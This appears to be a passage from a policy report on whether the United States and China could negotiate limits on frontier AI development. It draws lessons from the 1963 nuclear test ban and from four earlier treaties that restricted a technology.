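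The best evidence that the two sides see a way out comes from that same CCTV post, which many observers took as a statement of Beijing's terms. It called for both sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and for any rules to bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress also reports a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together. None of this is an offer to limit development, but it would give negotiators a starting point.

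The Center argues that Washington already meets much of the second demand, because it has restricted some American models but not Chinese open-weight ones. In one case it used export controls to take Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for weeks. But the administration has kept its framework for reviewing models secret, so Beijing can't easily check whether American companies obey it. The Center also thinks a Chinese offer to cooperate might change Bessent's mind about a pause, but Beijing has made no such offer.

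Trump and Xi are strong spokesmen. Trump has shown that he can keep an American company's models off the market, and he could probably stop a training run for a while. But a limit would have to last beyond January 2029, when his term ends, and he can't bind the next president. Haass's requirement of an acceptable process is also partly met. The AI dialogue exists, but neither government has said publicly that it will discuss limits there.

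No government has yet proposed a mutually enticing opportunity. China might gain relief from chip controls, and the United States might gain assurance that China would not overtake it, but each would have to give up something it now considers essential. The Center suggests a smaller step, that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. This would help both without requiring either to slow down, so it might build goodwill, but it wouldn't give them a reason to accept a limit.

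Public statements are an imperfect guide to what leaders would accept in private. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted in September that the first exchange took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump may be more flexible than he sounds, or he may be holding talks to satisfy people who are worried about AI, without intending to concede anything. Zartman would not count the latter as serious negotiation.

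### Pressure after the midterm elections

Stedman found in his study of Rhodesia that the catastrophe a leader fears may be defeat by rivals at home. He also thought a new leader may recognise a stalemate that the previous one did not. American politics could therefore change Washington's readiness to bargain even if China did nothing.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well. Representative Ansari's call for a pause is the clearest demand for a limit since the election, but it goes well beyond what the new majority has agreed on.

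The new Congress can hold hearings about the July incidents and make the administration explain its secret framework. A law would normally need Trump's signature, and he is unlikely to sign strict limits. Pressure from Congress might still make a deal with China more attractive to him, because if he expected limits on American companies anyway, he would have a reason to make sure Chinese companies faced them too.

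Chinese leaders don't face an election of this kind, so their readiness to bargain is more likely to depend on whether the Party comes to see AI as a threat to its own control. Outsiders would probably learn of such a change late.

### Signs that the situation is ripening

Zartman looks for leaders who say that they are stuck and that a deal is possible, together with evidence that they have reason to think so. In the US–China case, these developments would be good evidence:

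- Trump, Xi or one of their senior ministers says that building stronger models would make his own country less safe even if it stayed ahead.
- American officials stop saying that China won't pause, and name terms on which both countries would.
- The dialogue produces a shared definition of a genuine security threat, or technical officials begin discussing how to verify a slowdown.
- One government stops a training run by its own company after a failed safety test and tells the other why.
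- Washington offers to relax particular chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, or Beijing proposes the same exchange.
- Congress gives an agency clear authority to halt frontier training, so that a president could deliver what he promised.

Stopping a training run would be the most persuasive sign that a government is ready to bargain, because the government would give up something valuable before knowing whether its rival would do the same. Another summit or a warmer statement about human control would be much weaker evidence, since both leaders can offer those while still developing AI as fast as they can.

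The governments' reaction to the next serious incident would also show how ready they are to bargain. Using the new channel to share logs and compare causes might make each more confident that the other would cooperate, while blaming each other and tightening controls could make them less ready to negotiate. They might not have long to choose. Zartman warns that a ripe moment often passes sooner when rivals fail to use it, because they lose faith in negotiation or start to believe again that they can win.

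## How deadlocked talks produced the 1963 nuclear test ban

In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took ten days to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Their governments had been trying to agree on a complete ban since 1958. A near-war, a long dispute over inspections and several go-betweens with no power over either side all affected the narrower ban they accepted.

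The talks began because people feared fallout. In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Radioactive debris fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly to improve America's reputation, but the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission thought it kept the United States ahead. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing.

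### The experts' plan

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that July and August, at the Conference of Experts, to work out how to detect violations. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government saw the meeting as a formality before a treaty and sent a senior diplomat with its scientists. The Americans wanted to find out whether anyone could police a treaty.

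The experts soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea, which give off sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris. The only sign of a deep underground explosion is shaking ground, which earthquakes also cause. The experts had data from just one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). They planned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so all distant stations should record an upward jolt, whereas an earthquake should move the ground down at some of them.

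The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that reliable detection down to one kiloton would take about 650. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or who could order an inspection when the instrument readings were unclear.

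Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958, when treaty negotiations would begin. All three powers used the weeks before that date to test more weapons.

### The quarrel over earthquakes

In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that the experts had been too optimistic. New underground tests in Nevada suggested that earthquakes resembling a given explosion were 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions.

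By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. The Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but Burr and Montford found that the American work was so secret that the error took several years to emerge.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another difficulty when he calculated that a bomb set off inside a huge underground cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker than usual. Hiding a ten-kiloton explosion this way would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. When the Americans presented the theory in Geneva, the Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat.

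The two sides still came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. The Americans proposed to ban all but small underground tests, and the Soviet government agreed on condition that everyone also suspend the small ones. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris. But on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

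After that, the dispute centred on how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its territory.

| Date | What the United States and Britain wanted | What the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | Inspection of every suspicious event that instruments could not identify | Inspections subject to a veto |
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
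| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | Only by invitation |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No figure put forward | None |

Western figures for yearly inspections fell partly because seismology improved, but scientists could not determine how many inspections were enough. In June 1959 American officials discussed 100 a year, and by early 1963 President Kennedy was privately willing to accept five. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, thought an imperfect system would do if it made cheating risky, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted near certainty that cheating would be detected.

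The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a reason to object to inspections even if his country never cheated. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His worry had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society.

### The moratorium breaks down

Neither side tested while the negotiations continued, but no treaty bound them and nobody checked whether they were preparing to resume. On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it tested the next day. Richards and Zavales say that the series had obviously been in preparation for some time. The American laboratories were much less ready. Their government had not even let them buy cable, in case this looked like a plan to break the moratorium.

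Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the groundwork for their new weapons during the pause, which gave American opponents of a test ban a strong example of a breakout. In November the Soviet government withdrew its offer of inspections, and in January 1962 the three-power conference ended without even a joint statement.

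### The eight non-aligned states

Talks resumed in March 1962 in a new Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. It had five members from each of the two alliances and eight that belonged to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). On 16 April these eight presented a joint memorandum suggesting that countries run their own monitoring stations and report to an international scientific commission. If the commission could not explain an event, the parties "could invite" it to visit the site.

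The two sides read those words differently, as the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962) shows. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate, said no inspection could take place without an invitation. His American counterpart, Arthur Dean, said the memorandum made inspections obligatory, and complained that it left out the commission's size, voting rules and finances. Ethiopia's delegate had already explained that the eight were trying to break a deadlock and had not meant to write a treaty. Their vague wording allowed both sides to accept the memorandum as a basis for talks while still defending their old positions.

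In a confidential cable that May, the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the Americans admitted that they had deliberately created the impression of seriously exploring the eight states' memorandum while giving up no part of their own position. They expected trouble if the Soviet delegation produced a draft treaty based on it. The eight states could not punish anyone, but neither side wanted to be seen rejecting their proposal.

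That October, Burma's delegate said the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1249th Meeting* (1962). He pointed out that the Soviet government had been refusing all inspections but now accepted them by invitation, while the West was willing to rely on national stations and ask for fewer visits. Burma had helped write the memorandum and had an interest in praising it, but the Soviet change is good evidence for his claim because Tsarapkin himself described the change as accepting the eight states' compromise.

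New American research also contributed to the Western change by cutting the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Time reported that summer that Kennedy was considering nationally run stations after hearing about better detection methods. But the United States and Britain also borrowed from the memorandum. The new draft treaty they presented in August included an International Scientific Commission on which non-aligned countries would hold seven of the fifteen seats.

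The Soviet government rejected this draft because it still required inspections. It also rejected a shorter Western draft that would have banned every test except those underground. Less than a year later, it accepted a treaty almost identical to the shorter draft.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba brought the two powers close to war. After Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, Kennedy proposed in reply that they give priority to a test ban and to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons "as we step back from danger". Khrushchev wrote on 19 December that with the crisis over they could solve the "far simpler question" of testing. He again offered two or three inspections a year.

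Khrushchev thought two or three inspections a year would be enough, because he believed Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, at the end of October that Washington would accept two to four. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy said that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, though the interpreter supported Dean. Khrushchev felt betrayed, because he had already persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three.

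The two governments made more progress on automatic monitoring stations, nicknamed black boxes. Three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested them in September at one of the unofficial Pugwash conferences. Kennedy told Khrushchev that the American scientists had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. But within weeks, officials from both governments were discussing where to put the boxes. The American officials thought seven on Soviet territory might be enough, but the Soviet side would allow only three.

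Fear of war had brought the American and Soviet governments back to the subject, but their talks on inspections failed in January 1963. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not discuss more than three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

### Norman Cousins

Cousins edited the American magazine *Saturday Review* and had helped found the country's best-known group campaigning against nuclear tests. Wittner's *Looking Back* gives the fullest account of his diplomacy. In late 1962 Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to see Khrushchev about improving relations between the Vatican and Moscow. Before leaving, Cousins met Kennedy and offered to take a message. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as an important step towards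 them.

Cousins spent more than three hours alone with Khrushchev that December. Five days later, Khrushchev wrote his letter offering inspections. The visit may have encouraged him to write it, but the missile crisis and his mistaken belief about Dean's offer also gave him reasons to.

In March 1963, with the inspection talks deadlocked, Kennedy asked Cousins to go back and say that the United States really did want a treaty. This second mission was harder because Khrushchev was angry and suspicious. After six hours, Khrushchev accepted that the quarrel over numbers had been "an honest misunderstanding", but he did not raise his offer and said that Kennedy had to make the next move.

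Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, used. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June. He called for a fresh start on a test ban, promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and announced talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

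Official diplomats had meanwhile been arranging those talks. On 15 April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in a letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They offered to send senior envoys to Moscow and raised an idea from the neutral countries in Geneva, a single quota of inspections to cover several years. The three leaders had already agreed to high-level talks by the time Kennedy spoke, so Cousins's speech could improve the atmosphere for the Moscow talks but didn't bring them about.

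### Ten days in Moscow

On 2 July, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not insist on suspending underground tests as well.

Leaving underground tests out of the ban removed the need for inspectors, because both sides already agreed that they could detect the other tests from outside the country. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, an earlier paper for the US National Security Council, put the chance of detecting and identifying a Soviet air burst of ten kilotons or more at 90–100%. American instruments could detect underground explosions of that size just as reliably, but could not distinguish them from earthquakes.

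The envoys, Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain, met Khrushchev on 15 July. They first raised a complete ban, but he withdrew all his earlier concessions on inspections. He compared the promise that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise not to eat mice. The negotiators then turned to the narrower treaty and kept other disputes out of it. Khrushchev wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but the envoys put this off by saying they had to consult their allies. The Americans gave up a clause allowing nuclear explosions for engineering projects.

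Negotiators finished the text on 25 July. It had five short articles and did not mention verification. Any party could leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, a clause the White House needed to win over the Senate.

### The price of leaving out underground tests

Over the next three decades, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests, about one a week. Some of these tests released radioactive material that crossed borders, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Because the treaty allowed underground testing, the nuclear powers could keep developing new weapons.

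Kennedy had promised to continue testing underground, which the treaty allowed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's senior military officers, supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an extensive programme of these tests. Their support helped the treaty pass the Senate by 80 votes to 19. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later called the commitment to testing "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

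Non-aligned diplomats argued about a partial ban before it was signed. Burma's delegate doubted that it would last, arguing that a country that couldn't afford to test underground would not refrain from testing while its rival continued. That prediction was wrong, since the three powers stopped testing in the atmosphere. Ceylon's delegate correctly expected the arms race to continue underground.

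The treaty still sharply reduced fallout, although France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

The technical reason for leaving out underground tests soon weakened. In the early 1960s seismologists noticed that explosions produce much weaker waves along the earth's surface than earthquakes of similar size. By the late 1960s they could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. But governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996. Better verification was not enough to extend the treaty once armed forces and laboratories relied on underground testing.

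### What made agreement possible

The narrower scope mattered most to the final text, because the two sides never agreed on inspections. But it can't explain the timing, since Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959 and Khrushchev had rejected it then and again in 1962. The three powers took up an old proposal when their leaders became ready for it, which is consistent with ripeness theory.

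The Cuban missile crisis is part of the reason the superpowers were ready to agree. Richards and Zavales say it convinced both sides that they needed better relations. Burr and Montford also emphasise China, which was quarrelling with Moscow and preparing to test its first bomb. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. The missile crisis had already been over for nine months, so this motive helps explain why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 what he had refused the previous summer.

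Historians disagree most about Cousins. Wittner says Cousins played a critical role and calls the June speech the catalyst for the treaty. Kuznick, in *Peace For All Time*, goes further, saying Cousins made the thaw between Kennedy and Khrushchev possible. Burr and Montford consider him an important influence on the speech but give far more attention to official letters, military pressure and China. Wittner's account of the private meetings relies on Cousins's own memoir, so it may overstate what he achieved there. The evidence that he influenced the speech is stronger. Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, thought the State Department would never have proposed it.

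Cousins probably helped stop a misunderstanding from ending the talks, and gave Kennedy a way to show goodwill. The eight non-aligned states had kept negotiations moving a year earlier, though the final treaty left out the commission and inspections they had proposed. Neither Cousins nor the eight states could have made Khrushchev accept more inspectors.

### Comparison with talks on AI

American and Chinese negotiators would face several of the same problems. Inspectors in an AI data centre could learn valuable secrets, and each government would have to decide how much undetected cheating it could tolerate. One side could also use a pause in training to prepare for a breakout, as happened during the moratorium of 1958–61.

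The two governments also lack some of what helped in 1963. Fallout was already reaching people's milk, so voters could see that the harm was real. Governments carried out all the tests themselves and could stop them by order. American officials could also see a ban as a way to keep their lead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, argued that even a complete ban would favour the United States because it was ahead, while Trump and Bessent think the American lead in AI is a reason to keep developing it.

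The most important difference is that countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from another continent, but they can't detect the training of a model that way. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a more powerful model or serving customers. AI negotiators therefore have no obvious equivalent of the atmospheric ban, which was valuable and which each side could check from its own territory. A cap on the size of training runs comes closest, but companies could still improve their algorithms. Like the weapons laboratories after 1963, they would have reason to concentrate on what was still allowed.

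## Four earlier attempts to restrict a technology

The 1963 test ban restricted how countries could test a weapon that its three negotiating powers already had. Governments have also tried to put a technology under international ownership, fix the relative size of rival fleets, ban a whole class of weapon, and phase out a profitable industrial product.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of government consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone could not stop other countries from building them. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that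 no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch presented a tougher version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that international ownership would help inspectors because, if only the Authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would be breaking the rules. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment, with no Security Council veto to protect a violator.

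Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States could keep making bombs until the controls were working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, who objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

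The veto received more attention than it deserved. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably worthless, because if control broke down, the only real sanction would be the threat of war, which a veto could not prevent.

The Soviet Union's stated position softened during the autumn. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspectors, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

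These concessions probably meant little. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its policy "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

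American support was shallow too. Zaidi and Dafoe found that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope it had for the plan and was negotiating for propaganda. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. Some officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of them.

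Many people in the United States and Britain favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Washington never tried this. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, didn't know where to aim them, and expected any strike to start a general war in which the Soviet army would overrun Europe. This is some evidence against deterrence by sabotage, since even a country with a nuclear monopoly did not attack its rival's project. Today's large data centres would be much easier to find, but the fear of a wider war would remain.

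Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power. But they find it remarkable that the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. They attribute this to the recent war, the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and scientists who campaigned together for control. A proposal as ambitious as Plan A could therefore become official policy quickly after a shock, though the politicians who adopted it might not stay committed.

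They also list ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments owned and paid for early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead on AI. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. Nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful, so a country might never feel it had enough.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

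After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that they would struggle to afford or didn't want to pay for. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if the other two countries made large cuts. Under the final treaty, the United States gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

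The treaty text, in the Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), shows how precise such a limit can be. It defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. It listed by name every capital ship that each country could keep. As those ships grew old, the countries could replace them only up to these totals:

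- **United States and Britain:** 525,000 tons each
- **Japan:** 315,000 tons
- **France and Italy:** 175,000 tons each

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 barred new capital ships that exceeded 35,000 tons or carried guns larger than 16 inches. It also specified which parts governments had to remove from scrapped ships. Governments had to tell each other when they started and finished each replacement ship and how big it was, but no inspectors checked. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so each navy could learn a good deal about the others without inspections.

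*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington* (Costlow, 2022), by a former Pentagon official, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed what the governments had already decided. Britain was cutting its navy on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. The US Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that his country could not afford the fleet he had planned.

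Costlow also emphasises the capacity of American shipyards. Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American total but settled for 60%, because it expected to do worse in an unlimited race. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to fight near Japan.

The United States used its greater capacity to get a limit, even though this meant scrapping more ships than any other country. It now has a similar advantage in compute but has not used it to get a limit on AI. China is only months behind in AI models, so it has less reason to accept second place than Japan had.

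Once the treaty limited battleships, the navies competed in other ships. They could build any number of cruisers, as long as each was no more than 10,000 tons and its guns no larger than 8 inches. Japan led in heavy cruisers, which it intended as substitutes for the battleships it could not build. The treaty did not restrict submarines either. In 1930 the powers extended the limits to some of these ships, but with many exceptions. A ceiling on training compute could similarly push companies to compete on algorithms.

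Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio. On the day Tokyo agreed to it, a senior naval officer, Katō Kanji, reportedly shouted in tears that war with America had begun. Plan A might cause similar resentment, since it would give China 57% as much compute as the United States, close to the 60% Japan was allowed in capital ships.

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, according to *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934). In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan demanded an end to the ratio system and promised not to expand its navy. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Japanese delegates walked out of new talks in London in January 1936. The treaty expired at the end of that year.

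People still disagree about whether the naval treaties did more good than harm. Costlow thinks they contributed to the war in the Pacific, because American and British leaders held back from building ships in the hope of further agreements, and Japan attacked before they could recover. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and the public instead. The timing supports Stimson, because in 1936 the United States still planned to wait until 1942 to reach the strength the treaties allowed. But Costlow could still be right, because the negotiations could have discouraged even legal building if Congress expected new treaties to make new ships useless.

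### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research on them and allowed inspectors to visit suspected sites. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text in 1971, they removed both provisions, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

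The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already renounced such weapons in 1969. Compliance would also have been difficult to check, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample.

At the end of 1971, as the negotiators were finishing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. It continued into the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

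The ban may have made the weapons more valuable to Moscow, because a country that cheats while others comply becomes the only one with the weapon. The Soviet government also risked little by signing. Other countries could report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any action there, a problem Baruch had foreseen in 1946.

Other countries did find signs of the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise for more than a decade.

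On 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused Moscow of violating the convention. Ken Alibek was the deputy head of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the secret work. He took the official denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), Karpov told Alibek that he knew "none of what is written here is true". So at least one senior diplomat knew that he was passing on a lie.

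Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme existed and ordered it to stop. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program*, say that his order was not obeyed. A leader who wants to keep a promise may be unable to make his own laboratories comply. The same could happen with a halt to AI research, because companies or military laboratories might continue without telling their president.

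False accusations made violations still harder to judge. From 1949 the Soviet Union repeatedly and falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons, according to Leitenberg's testimony in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). Accusations continue today, by the United States against Russia and North Korea, and by Russia against the United States.

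The convention has 189 parties, and Finke notes that none has ever withdrawn. This does not show that the convention succeeded, because the Soviet Union could remain a party and secretly ignore it. The convention has still made biological weapons disreputable, since no government now admits to wanting them. This may deter some countries from starting a programme, though it did not deter the Soviet Union, the country most able to run a large one.

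### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed this for years.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to research but not to specific cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a full phase-out, which rich countries completed for most uses by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

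Three features made the protocol attractive to governments and companies that might have resisted it:

- **Substitutes.** DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, and a worldwide limit meant that competitors could not undercut it with the old chemicals.
- **Trade measures.** Members stopped buying CFCs from countries outside the protocol and later stopped selling CFCs to them. Staying out therefore meant losing customers and suppliers.
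- **Help for poorer countries.** They received ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their factories to change over. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined soon after the fund was agreed.

Governments report their own production and trade of CFCs, but scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. This case is relevant to limits on AI because China corrected a violation that foreigners had detected without first sending inspectors into its factories. However, AI training leaves no evidence in the air, so it couldn't be detected this way.

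The protocol also led many companies to replace CFCs with chemicals that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too. They had time to correct the mistake because the damage built up over decades.

Finke contrasts that gradual damage with the rapid progress of AI. The Vienna Convention let governments start with research and decide on restrictions later. Finke would also use two stages for AI, but would start with restrictions and let governments decide later when it was safe to relax them.

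### How frontier AI compares

| Attempt | What it restricted | Who was ahead | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | United States, the only country with the bomb | International ownership and inspection | No agreement; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Britain in existing ships, the United States in capacity to build | National reports on ships that were hard to hide | Limits until the end of 1936, but a race in cruisers |
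| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | Soviet Union, after the United States stopped | Complaints to the Security Council, but no inspections | About 20 years of secret Soviet violation |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy ozone | American and European companies | National reports and measurements of the air | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs |
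| Proposed limit on frontier AI | Training compute and perhaps research | United States, by about seven months | Chip counts, satellites and inspectors | No negotiations yet |

Large clusters of AI chips are like battleships in that they are expensive and a treaty could list them. Research on better algorithms is closer to biological weapons work, because much of it looks the same as legitimate research. A limit on compute alone therefore has better precedents than a ban on research, but it would leave more room for dangerous progress.

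AI chips also resemble CFCs in earning private companies a lot of money. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues borrows one of Montreal's methods: it would deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay out. This would put strong pressure on most countries but less on China, which is building its own chip industry. The draft has no equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals. Companies could keep selling today's models and narrow applications, but these wouldn't replace the profits or military power they hope to get from stronger AI.

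The Montreal Protocol's fund might be easier to copy. Countries without a frontier developer would have more reason to support a limit if they received cheap access to existing models and help using them. That would not persuade the United States or China to accept a limit, but it could make it harder for a company to move its work elsewhere.

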